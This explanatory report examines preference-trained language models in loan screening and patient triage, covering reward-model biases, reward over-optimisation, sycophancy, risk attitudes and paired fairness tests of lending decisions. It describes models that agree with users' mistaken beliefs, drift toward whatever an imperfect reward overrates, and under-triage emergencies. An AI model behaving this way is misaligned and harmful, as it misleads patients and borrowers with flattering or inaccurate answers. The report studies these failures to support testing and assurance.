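# Using preference-trained language models to screen loans and triage patients: how errors add up, why they go unseen, and what assurance could require

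## What preference-trained models are and how they enter loan and triage decisions

A preference-trained model is a language model, a program that produces text, that its developer has adjusted to give the answers people judge better. Most well-known chatbots run on such models. Lenders have begun to use them in and around loan screening, the sorting of credit applications into approve, deny or refer to a person. Technology companies and health services use or test them for triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where. Both tasks are much older than language models and have their own statistical tools and written rules. Judging whether a preference-trained model belongs in such a decision requires knowing what its training rewarded and where in the decision it is used, since a draft memorandum that a credit officer rewrites is very different from an automatic refusal.

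### How the training works

The developer first trains the model on a very large collection of web pages, books and code to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. After every prediction, a training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. With enough training, the model can convincingly continue a cardiology textbook or a loan agreement. It can continue a forum post full of bad advice equally well, because training rewards likely text regardless of its quality.

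To get from likely text to good answers, the developer has the model write two answers to the same prompt and asks a rater which is better. Raters may be contractors, specialists or ordinary users, and sometimes another model stands in for them. They compare answers because people agree more readily on which of two is better than on a mark out of ten. The developer then fits a reward model to these choices. This is usually a copy of the language model with its output changed to a single number, so that it takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. The standard way to connect scores to choices is a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

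P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose a user describes tightness in the chest. Answer A advises going to the emergency department, and answer B advises resting and calling the doctor on Monday. If the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82. The reward model predicts that raters will pick A about 82 times in 100. The penalty in fitting is small if the rater picked A (−ln 0.82, about 0.2) and larger if the rater picked B (−ln 0.18, about 1.7), in which case the fitting algorithm changes the scores much more. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle at the values that best predict the raters' choices.

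Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%. A score on its own has no unit and no natural zero. The 82% is a prediction about raters, not the chance that the user is having a heart attack, and nobody checked it against patient outcomes.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the language model drifts too far from the starting model. They do this because the reward model predicts raters' preferences well only for answers like those the raters compared, and because it has biases that heavy optimisation can exploit. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, trains the language model directly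 on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model. It makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one than it was in the starting model. Leading developers now also use reinforcement learning with other signals, such as whether code passes its tests or how another model grades an answer against written criteria.

A finished product therefore goes through several stages of training, and the company that deploys it adds instructions and surrounding software. A test can measure the product's mistakes without identifying the stage that caused them.

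*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) blames unsafe triage on the training objectives. It is a perspective article, and several of its authors work at a company, Atman Labs. It argues that predicting text trains a model to extend what is present in a patient's account, while preference tuning trains it to be helpful and agreeable, and that neither represents the fact that a missed catastrophe is far worse than an unnecessary scan. This seems right as a description of the two basic objectives. The article's further claim, that no stage of training required the models to represent this difference, is harder to accept, because outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial developer's data. An emergency physician working as a rater would presumably reject an answer that missed a heart attack, so the comparisons would reflect some of the difference.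 They would reflect it only weakly, because in the basic format a comparison records which answer won but not by how much, so a fatal omission and a clumsy paragraph each count as one lost comparison. Some developers also record how strongly the rater preferred the winner, which helps a little.

### How a credit score differs

A conventional credit score starts from records of past loans. The lender knows each borrower's income, debts and payment history at the time of the application, and it knows who later defaulted. In the simplest common method, logistic regression, an analyst looks for the weights b that make the recorded defaults most probable:

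P(default) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + …)))

Credit scores use the same curve that Bradley and Terry used, but they estimate the probability that a borrower will default, while reward models estimate the probability that a rater will choose one piece of writing over another. A lender can check credit scores against repayments. Among 1,000 loans with an estimated default risk of 5%, about 50 should default, and if 120 do, the score is wrong. Reward scores can't be checked against repayments in this way. Statistical clinical risk scores work like credit scores, with death or admission to intensive care within a set period as the recorded outcome.

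Fitting to outcomes also has well-known faults. A lender sees repayment only from the applicants it accepted, so its records contain little about the people it turned away, and a hospital's admissions reflect earlier decisions about whom to admit. Several of the triage scales that emergency nurses use began as expert consensus and were checked statistically afterwards. A preference-trained model can also produce a number when asked. It may write that an applicant has a 5% chance of default, and the figure may be accurate, but preference training did not calibrate it to a default rate. The lender can do so by comparing the model's figures with its own repaid and defaulted loans and correcting them, which amounts to fitting a credit score on top of the model.

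European banks still seem to use older methods for most of their credit scoring. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that European supervisors held with 13 banks using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. For credit scoring, the banks mainly used models built from decision trees, which split applicants by a series of questions about their data. None of the 13 let a model keep learning after deployment. The supervisors warn against generalising from such a small sample.

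### Two decisions, four errors

Each task can go wrong in two directions, and institutions find out about the errors in very different ways.

| Task | Error | What happens | How the error comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan screening | Wrongful denial | The lender refuses an applicant who meets its own standard | Seldom: without a loan there is no repayment record |
| Loan screening | Bad loan | The lender grants credit and the borrower does not repay | Through arrears, months or years later |
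| Triage | Under-triage | The patient gets a less urgent rating than the case warrants | When the patient comes back sicker, perhaps to a different hospital |
| Triage | Over-triage | The patient gets a more urgent rating than the case warrants | Often the same day, when a clinician examines the patient |

A loan can default even if the lender was right to approve it. If a lender accepts applicants with an estimated default risk of up to 5%, about one in twenty of those at the limit will default even when the estimates are perfect, and the lender has priced that in. A wrongful denial, however, is a wrong decision by definition, because the refusal is judged against the lender's own standard at the time.

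A triage tool can under-triage a patient by failing to ask for information it needs. In an illustrative case from Sivanathan and colleagues, a 41-year-old woman tells a consumer triage tool that she has had a headache since yesterday. She does not mention that the pain peaked within seconds or that it began as she lifted a suitcase, both of which point towards bleeding around the brain. The tool does not ask, lists the bleed only as one of the possibilities when prompted, and assigns her to routine follow-up. Because the tool makes this decision without misreading anything she typed, the case shows why an assessor has to count the unasked question as part of the triage decision. Similarly, a lending model might refuse a self-employed applicant without requesting the tax return that would have shown enough income.

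In both tasks the system usually has a third option, such as referring the application to a person or asking the patient another question. This delays the decision, and whoever eventually makes it can still make either error.

### What lenders use in late 2026

It is hard to learn much about language models from counts of "AI" in banking. ECB Banking Supervision said in a February 2026 speech that more than 85% of large supervised banks use AI in some form. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on a survey of 628 organisations, including 352 financial firms. It finds that 54% of responding firms are at the pilot stage or beyond with AI for credit risk and underwriting, with 26% at full deployment and 28% piloting or developing systems. Both the ECB and Cambridge figures combine all kinds of AI, so a bank that uses a tree-based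 score and no language model in lending counts the same as one that has a language model draft its credit papers. The Cambridge survey also reports that 71% of firms are adopting generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and 75% classical machine learning, but those figures cover a firm's whole business, not just credit. About 63% of firms run internal workflows on models that an outside company trained, and 76% use OpenAI's models, so a lender that brings a language model into its credit process is very likely to bring in a preference-trained one.

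Surveys of generative AI in credit address the question more directly, though they are getting old. McKinsey (2025), in slides for an association of credit portfolio managers, reported that every participating institution was testing at least one use. The common uses were synthesising information for credit decisions, drafting memoranda, assessing data and spotting early signs of trouble. In late 2023, 80% of North American institutions expected to implement such a use within a year, but about 30% of North American respondents had deployed one by the time of the slides. McKinsey's undated article *Banking on gen AI in the credit business* reports that 24% of institutions had fully deployed assistants for miscellaneous tasks such as converting documents and answering quick questions. None had fully deployed a system to synthesise information for credit decisions, though 27% were piloting one.

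Accounts from individual banks are more concrete but less independent. One institution in McKinsey's *The future is agentic* uses several cooperating AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of steps on their own, to draft financial-risk analyses of corporate borrowers. McKinsey says that the time per analysis fell by half and that a credit officer must still review and edit the draft before approval. In the same article, Deutsche Bank's chief risk officer, Marcus Chromik, says that agents help draft analyses for his credit officers and that "it's early days". China Merchants Bank says that AI cut average service time for small-business credit from 36 hours to 2.72 and can generate around 90% of the content of some due-diligence reports, according to The Asian Banker's *Deutsche Bank plans 15-to-two core overhaul as banks quantify AI gains*.

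In the United States, PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* describes agents that, according to the company that sells them, cut compliance reviews of small-business loan applications from 8–10 hours to less than one. It also reports a pilot at Customers Bank that closed selected commercial loans in seven days instead of the usual 30 to 60. Accounting advisers who spoke to Lugo (2026), in *Banks are using AI to review loans*, described a similar division of work for loan losses, in which AI does the routine work on the file and people decide how much money to set aside.

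In all of these uses, language models read and draft, and a person makes the final decision. That division may not last long. The Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) describes how a bank might move from using a model for drafting to using it for decisions without noticing. The bank buys a tool to enter figures from borrowers' accounts into its standard format. The tool begins to flag loan conditions that a borrower is close to breaching, then it drafts passages of the credit memorandum. After a while, risk ratings move with its output, although nobody has updated the credit policy. The scenario is a lawyer's hypothetical, with no count of banks where this has happened, but it is plausible. The surveys above would miss it because a bank in that position would truthfully report that people make its credit decisions.

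There is very little public evidence that language models approve or refuse loan applicants without human involvement. McKinsey proposes that agents instantly decide simple, low-risk cases. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the US bank regulator's November 2026 framework for examiners covers generative and agentic systems in credit decisions and singles out real-time decisions as a higher-consequence use. Regulators evidently think such use is already happening or close enough to prepare for. Nobody has published how many applicants have been assessed this way.

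### What patients and health services use

The largest use in health care bypasses institutions. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot that advises the public on health and on how urgently to seek care. Within weeks OpenAI reported about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), which also reports that the product under-triaged more than half of the emergencies in a structured test. The user count is OpenAI's own, reported secondhand, and includes people seeking any kind of health information. The number asking whether to go to hospital that night could be far smaller but still very large. Patients who use a consumer chatbot make the triage decision themselves, and clinics may never learn that the chatbot influenced it.

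England's National Health Service is moving a triage tool in the NHS App from trial to general use. The tool adapts its questions to the patient's replies, then either directs the patient to a GP, a pharmacy, an emergency department or self-care, or passes the information to clinicians who set priorities. In its July 2026 announcement, *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*, NHS England promises to reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and all users of the app by April 2028. The announcement does not state what kind of model the tool uses, so the model may or may not be preference-trained.

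The trial behind the rollout took place at one Sussex practice with 23,000 patients, and its headline result was a 29% fall in the number of people queuing on the phone. Stan (2026), in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*, reports that health leaders questioned the evidence base. *Statistics, claims and AI* (Trust the Evidence, 2026) reports that, according to the press office, the figure compares monthly averages from the practice's phone system for one winter and spring with those for the same months a year later. Trust the Evidence could not obtain the evaluation itself. Without a comparison practice, anything else that changed in Sussex that year could account for part of the fall. Even if the tool caused all of it, the figure measures access, not how many patients the tool sent to the wrong place.

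NHS 24, Scotland's telephone health service, handles around two million urgent calls a year. Its call handlers now work with what ITPro's *Upgrading mission-critical services with AI, without causing disruption* calls an AI-powered clinical reasoning engine, which could mean a language model or a large set of rules written by clinicians. RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* sets out an evaluation with the University of Oxford, undertaken because AI-supported triage has begun in parts of the NHS and little is known about how services use it or how well it works.

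Research studies describe the systems much better, but their settings are unlike ordinary practice. Google's AMIE, a conversational system built on a language model, took histories from patients who had booked urgent primary-care appointments in Boston. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* gives the results for 98 patients seen between April and November 2025. Clinicians watched the conversations and never had to stop one for safety, though the researchers flagged one fabricated statement and clarified clinical points in five cases. Sivanathan and colleagues point out that clinic staff had already screened out anyone who seemed to need emergency care. The study can therefore support using AMIE for intake with patients screened this way, but it provides almost no evidence about whether AMIE would catch an emergency.

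The same paper raises a similar objection to a study of an autonomous primary-care system, whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 encounters. That figure covers only cases where the system's confidence cleared a preset threshold; agreement was 87.0% in the excluded cases. The paper also cites a trial of a language model that advised clinicians in sixteen Kenyan clinics. The model's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of encounters. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

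## How preference training leaves errors in what a model aims at

Preference training relies on how answers read to raters, who seldom learn whether the patient recovered or the borrower repaid. This often works, because raters notice many mistakes. When it fails, the learned objective (what training taught the model to aim at) differs from what the lender or hospital wanted. The error can start with the raters' preferences. A reward model can then amplify those preferences or introduce others, and optimisation pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model scores too highly.

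### From raters' tastes to reward-model biases

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' judgments with people's on five features of writing that have little to do with whether an answer is right: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate that feature, then rewrote the result to undo the exaggeration. Both answers in a pair had therefore been rewritten, and they differed mainly in that feature. Four reward models scored each pair, and three people judged it. For most features, the people were crowd workers who earned a dollar for a task of three to four minutes. Commercial developers can hire specialists and give them more time, but even a cardiologist with an hour would have only the text to judge from.

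The reward models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time and the verbose one 60.1%. People chose structured answers, such as lists, almost as often, and the models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of the pairs testing structure. They differed on more than half of the pairs testing vagueness and jargon, and on 39.4% of pairs across all five features.

Vagueness is probably the most troubling of these for triage. "See a doctor if your symptoms get worse" is hard to fault, whereas "go to hospital tonight if the pain spreads to your arm" is specific enough to be wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that this is why vague claims go unpenalized in the training comparisons. The vague answers in their study were about research on language technology, though, so the rate can't be assumed to hold for symptoms.

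They also correlated the amount of each feature with the choices, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the feature fully determines the choice. The average was +0.36 for a reward model's choices, a clear lean towards the exaggerated features, and −0.12 for people's, a slight lean against them. The training comparisons seem to partly explain this difference. In a sample of 2,500, annotators had picked the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers used a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used jargon. The annotators' preference for jargon was very mild, yet jargon produced one of the largest gaps between reward models and people.

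To test this, the researchers retrained the reward models with extra comparisons in which the losing answer had the unwanted feature. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. This is decent evidence that the comparisons contributed a lot to the biases towards vagueness and jargon. For structure and agreement with the user, disagreement rose by four or five points. The reward models had favoured those features no more than people did, and the retraining made them favour the features too little.

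### Which biases yield to correction

Newer reward models still have such biases, although some are now in the opposite direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four at or near the state of the art and one older. They mostly used questions with known answers, which let them distinguish a bias from a defensible preference.

Their test of overconfidence is the most directly relevant to loans and triage. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers and left others plain. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was plain. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one dropped by an average of 22.6%. In a clinic or a credit department, an admission of doubt should often send the case to a person, and a language model trained to maximize such scores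 would learn to leave it out.

The researchers then tried to remove the biases without retraining. For overconfidence, they averaged the reward model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to a score) over hedged answers and over plain answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, p. From the activations h of any new answer they subtracted the part lying along that direction:

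h′ = h − (p · h) p

The reward model then computes its score from h′. The same procedure works for any bias that researchers can capture with pairs of examples, if one direction accounts for most of the bias.

| Bias | How the researchers tested it | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A correct maths answer, short or padded, against a wrong one | The older model favours padding; several newer ones penalise it | The gap shrinks |
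| Overconfidence | The same answer, hedged or plain | All five favour plain wrong answers over hedged wrong ones | The bias shrinks in all five |
| Position | The correct option moved between places A to D | Results shift by 2 to 28% with position | The shift shrinks in three of five |
| Sycophancy | The user suggests a wrong answer to a question the reward model otherwise gets right | The wrong answer wins 24% to 63% of the time | No clean fix: helpful agreement falls too |
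| Model style | Scores compared with how typical the text is of a particular language model | A weak correlation, about 0.1 on average and up to 0.4 for single models | Classed as resistant to this method |

The correction lowered average accuracy on a general test of reward models only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3% at worst. The newer reward models were trained on data that developers had curated to stop them favouring long answers, and some now pick a short wrong answer over a long correct one. So when a vendor says it has dealt with length bias, a buyer still doesn't know whether the remaining bias favours long answers or short ones.

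Fein and colleagues did not examine how much a language model picks up these biases when it is trained to maximize the scores. That depends on how strongly the training optimizes for high scores.

### Pushing too hard on an imperfect score

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is to generate N answers and keep the one with the highest score. With a handful of candidates, the winner is usually a good answer, since quality accounts for most of the difference in scores. With thousands, many candidates are good, so the winner is increasingly likely to be one that the reward model overrates. If the overrated feature also does harm, as when confident phrasing replaces a warning, true quality eventually falls as N grows while the score keeps rising, which researchers call reward over-optimisation.

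Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the standard measurement in 2023. They could not ask people to judge so many answers, so a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, and they optimised against "proxy" reward models trained on its choices. They measured optimisation by K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. For picking the best of N answers, the usual value is:

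K = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) recount in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of K, then stalled or fell beyond some point. Even while the score is rising, further gains soon require many more candidates. Four candidates give a K of 0.64, and doubling the gain requires four times that K, which takes about 34 candidates. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), researchers have since seen the same rise and fall with other training methods, including direct preference optimisation, and across model sizes.

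What the 2023 work left unclear was how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues derive an upper limit. If M is the number of comparisons, σ the spread in true quality among answers, and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then:

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of two quantities, the optimisation K or the logarithm of the data pM, sets the limit. Raising K well past the logarithm of pM gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. To check the formula, the researchers had a gold model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 comparisons, trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them, and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could deliver. This peak grew with the square root of ln M, a curve that explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well,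 so the exact shape of the growth is less certain than its slowness. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √(ln M) by about 40%, from about 2.5 to 3.6.

These experiments have two limits. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from an existing model instead of training a language model against the proxies. The gold model's scores, which stand in for the truth, are also themselves predictions of what raters like. The results describe the damage from having too few comparisons. Collecting more would not help with a taste that the raters share, because a reward model with unlimited data would learn that taste perfectly.

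### Agreeing with the user's mistake

Sycophancy, agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy, is the best-studied example of a shared taste. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) found that it can increase even with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, assumptions that remove the data problem.

The argument starts from the known solution to the training problem. If the developer maximises reward r with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. β sets how strongly the reward changes the model. Suppose a patient writes that his chest pain is surely indigestion, the starting model agrees 20% of the time, and every answer that agrees scores one point more than every answer that corrects him. With β at 1,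 the odds of agreeing rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × e, or about 0.68, so the model agrees 40% of the time. If the correcting answers had scored one point more instead, agreement would have dropped to about 8%. If the starting model had agreed only 1% of the time, the harmful one-point bias towards agreement would have raised that to just 2.7%. Because training multiplies the starting model's probabilities, this bias has less effect when the starting model already gives the correct answer almost every time.

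Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 answers to each that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of N answers, increasing N raised the rate of agreement on those questions and lowered it on the others. They also compared one model before and after reinforcement learning, and found that it agreed with users' mistakes more often overall after training.

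Raters may favour agreement because they find it kinder or because they hold the same mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as happens when a chatbot collects ratings from its users. If they are right, patients' ratings would be a poor source of training data for triage, since a patient who thinks they have indigestion will tend to like being told so.

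The paper also derives the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward for answers that endorse a false belief. In the indigestion example, the penalty would be one point. The correction is only theoretical in the paper, and using it requires a detector that identifies such answers during training. An answer can endorse a false belief through its framing or through what it leaves out, and heavy optimisation against an imperfect detector would also favour the sycophantic answers it misses.

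### Does training for good behaviour change attitudes to risk?

Training a model to be harmless may also make it too cautious with money, though this worry is more speculative. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, on question-and-answer examples of harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. They gave it $10 and asked how much it would stake on an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it. Over 100 repetitions, the original model staked $6.98 on average. After training on harmlessness alone it staked $5.00, and after training on all three principles it staked $1.82. When asked directly about risk, the model trained on all three described itself as risk-averse in about 98% of its answers. It also staked less than the others when told to love risk.

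The bet has an expected gain of zero, so staking less isn't a mistake. A forecasting task with real outcomes is more informative. The researchers had each version read companies' earnings calls and predict whether capital spending would rise or fall. Versions trained on one principle predicted later spending better than the starting model did. The version trained on all three gave nearly every company a score close to zero, and its scores had no significant relationship with what the companies later spent.

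This result supports only limited conclusions. The training set had about 180 examples, roughly 60 for each principle, so the combined version saw three times as many examples as the single-principle versions. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of combining principles from the effect of more training. The researchers also describe no reward model or preference optimisation, so they tested fine-tuning on exemplary answers, which is related to preference training but not the same.

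In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) compared models from different stages of training and found a much smaller shift. On a 13-question scale of financial risk tolerance, a pretrained Llama model scored 27.8 and its instruction-tuned version 25.6. For Qwen, another family of open models, the scores were 26.9 and 22.7. All four scores count as average. The tuned versions also responded far more to instructions. The tuned Llama scored 42 when told to be aggressive and 15 when told to be cautious, while the pretrained one scored 31 and 21. This is hard to reconcile with the Mistral experiment, in which the model's caution was hard to change.

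The study does not separate the stages of training as clearly as its labels imply. The models it calls "RLHF-aligned" appear to be a mathematics model and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, neither of them an ordinary assistant, and the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models had also been through preference training at their developers. The study's evidence on deliberately changing a model's attitude to risk is more convincing. The researchers chose a target attitude and trained models on choices between lotteries that fit it. Direct preference optimisation reproduced the target's choices in 85–98% of new cases, and supervised fine-tuning did so in 58–97%. The change appeared mainly in answers about financial risk and much less in those about health and safety.

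Neither study tested lending. If the caution in the Mistral experiment carried over to loan screening, it would add wrongful denials, though a lender could offset a uniform shift toward denial by moving its decision threshold. In triage, the same caution should produce over-triage, but the test of ChatGPT Health mentioned earlier found frequent under-triage of emergencies, so a single trait of caution instilled by training doesn't explain much here.

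### What pretraining contributes, and what preference training removes

Some biases are in place before any rater compares two answers. Pretraining can affect the final model both through the language model being trained and through the reward model, which is itself built from a pretrained language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) showed the second effect in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used ten reward models to score every word or word-piece in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Reward models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The difference appeared even between reward models that the same developer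 had trained on the same comparisons.

The researchers found the same split in the word probabilities of the pretrained Llama and Gemma models. They also trained reward models from both families with identical data and settings, and report that the difference was surprisingly durable. Giving one-word answers about the greatest thing ever is very different from assessing a credit file, but the result means that a developer who reuses trusted preference data on a new base model can't assume that the old reward model's test results still hold.

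Preference training also removes errors. In the sycophancy experiments, the reward favoured correcting the user on most questions, and on those questions the model endorsed fewer mistakes with more optimisation. Reward models have improved as well. The oldest one that Fein and colleagues tested favoured the user's wrong answer 63% of the time, and the best of the newer ones did so 24% of the time. In the Mistral experiment, modest training improved the spending forecasts. Whether preference training makes a given triage or loan model better or worse on balance probably depends on the kind of case, and an average over all cases would hide this.

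### Tracing an error to a stage of training

Suppose a loan model recommends worse terms for one of two applicants whose files differ only in race. The cause could be the pretraining text, the example answers used in fine-tuning, the raters, the reward model, or the bank's own instructions, and auditors who examine only the finished product can't tell which.

Someone with access to the intermediate versions could start by running the same cases on each: the pretrained model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after preference training, and the product with its instructions. Shapira and colleagues did this on a small scale, comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning. A pretrained model may not answer a question in the expected form, so the fairest measure is the probability that each version assigns to "approve" and "deny" given the same file. The comparison shows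 at which stage the gap appears or widens. If that stage is preference training, the comparison can't separate the effects of the raters, the reward model and the algorithm.

To find the source of an error, the developer has to repeat the preference-training stage with one ingredient changed. Suppose a triage model under-rates the urgency of 20% of patients who offer an innocent explanation for their symptoms. The developer trains two base models, A and B, each with the original comparisons and again with comparisons corrected so that they no longer favour agreeing with the patient, and repeats each run with several random seeds. If the error rate falls from 20% to 8% on A and from 22% to 10% on B, the comparisons account for 12 points on either base model. If the rate is about 20% on A and 8% on B regardless of the comparisons, the difference between A and B comes from the base model. The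 developer could also vary the strength of optimisation, since an error driven by the reward model should grow as optimisation gets stronger.

The error may not come from a single stage. In the indigestion example, a biased reward raised agreement from 20% to 40% in one starting model and from 1% to 2.7% in another. Either correcting the reward or using a starting model that was surer of its facts would have prevented the rise to 40%. There is then no unique way to divide the error between the stages, though there is still an answer to which change would reduce it most.

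Researchers can run such experiments on open models, at considerable expense. A bank or hospital that buys access to a commercial model normally has neither the intermediate versions nor the training data. It can vary its own instructions, compare successive releases, and ask the developer for results from earlier stages. To decide whether the product is acceptable today, it needs the product's error rates on its own kind of cases, wherever the errors came from. Their origin matters when somebody has to repair them, or when the developer replaces the base model or the reward model and the buyer needs to know which of its old test results it can still use.

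## Testing a loan-screening model before it is used

A lender can find some of a model's errors without knowing which applicants would have repaid. It can run the same application through the model twice, changing only a detail that its credit standard ignores, such as the applicant's name. If the model approves one copy and refuses the other, one of those decisions must be wrong. Economists have tested employers this way for decades by sending out matching CVs under different names. The method misses any error that affects both copies, so a model that wrongly refuses every self-employed applicant would still pass a test that changes only the name.

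### How to run a paired test

The lender starts with real applications, or with simulated ones that have a realistic mix of incomes, debts and credit scores. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) warns that an audit on unrepresentative cases can overestimate or underestimate the disparity among the people a model serves. The sample should include past refusals, because some will be near the approval line, where a small push is most likely to change the decision.

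The tester then makes two copies of each application that differ in one feature. Writing "Race: Black" or "Race: White" gives the cleanest comparison, but few lenders would put that line in the file. Changing the name or city is more realistic, but the comparison is less clean because a city also carries information about house prices and jobs. Both kinds of test are worth running, with names drawn at random from a long list so that the result doesn't depend on any one name.

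Both copies go through the system exactly as the lender will use it, with the same model version, instructions, output format and randomness setting. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, found that the amount of information in the prompt could reverse a result. Command R, an open model, charged Black applicants on average 97 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) less than white applicants when the prompt gave only a credit score and the applicant's race, but 23 basis points more when it gave a fuller mortgage application. If several AI agents share the work, each pair has to go through the whole chain. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) runs 24,000 variants of credit applications through simulated teams with a credit analyst, a risk officer and a borrower advocate, and audits the intermediate steps as well as the final approval.

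To estimate the gap, the tester needs only the number of pairs, n, and the pairs that split. Let b be the pairs in which the model approves only the white applicant, and c those in which it approves only the Black applicant:

gap = (b − c) / n

McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose a lender runs 2,500 pairs, and 150 split in favour of the white applicant and 75 in favour of the Black applicant. The gap is 75/2,500, or 3 percentage points. If race made no systematic difference, each of the 225 splits would be equally likely to go either way, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √225, or 15. The observed difference of 75 is five standard deviations, and McNemar's statistic is the square of that, 25. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 one time in twenty, and a value of 25 or more less than one time in a million. The 95% confidence interval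 for the gap runs from about 1.8 to 4.2 points.

The same gap in 100 pairs, with six splits one way and three the other, gives a statistic of only 1, which could easily be due to chance. If 9% of pairs split, as in the example, a lender needs about 7,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap.

Splits in opposite directions also cancel out in the gap. If 150 pairs had split each way, the gap and the statistic would both be zero, even though 12% of the pairs had received different decisions. Some splits may come from random variation in the model's output. Running unchanged applications twice shows how many splits to expect from this variation alone.

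The lender should then repeat the calculation by credit quality. In the example, the 500 applications nearest the approval line might account for 110 of the 150 splits in favour of white applicants and 40 of the 75 in favour of Black ones. The gap would be 14 points among those 500 and a quarter of a point among the other 2,000. The average of 3 points would understate the gap near the line and overstate it elsewhere.

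Testing many features raises the risk of false alarms, because one in twenty harmless features will cross the 3.84 threshold by chance. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) divide the 5% allowance by the number of features tested, so with 20 features the statistic has to exceed about 9.1. They also automate the choice of features. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes details that might affect the decision, and the pipeline tests each detail on up to 2,500 applications. This can uncover biases that nobody thought to look for, but it also produces some odd files, such as an applicant with a Hispanic name and a Hindu affiliation, so someone should read a sample of the pairs.

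### The mortgage experiment

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed published test of this kind in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They took 1,000 real mortgage applications from the 2022 records that US lenders have to disclose. The public records leave out credit scores, so the researchers gave each application scores of 640, 715 and 790 in turn. At each score, they labelled the applicant Black in one version and white in another. They used the resulting 6,000 prompts to ask GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from early 2024, whether to approve the loan and which interest rate to offer, from 3% to 10%.

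Applications labelled Black were 8.5 percentage points less likely to be recommended for approval, and their suggested interest rates were 35 basis points higher. A white applicant's credit score would have to fall by about 120 points to lower the approval rate as much, or by about 30 points to raise the interest rate as much. These figures appear in the paper's August 2025 version and in the slides Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) presented under the same title in January 2026.

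The gaps were larger for riskier loans. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 points and the rate gap was 47 basis points. On an average loan of $334,000, that rate gap adds roughly $35,000 in interest over 30 years. For applicants with high debts relative to income, the approval gap was about 15 points.

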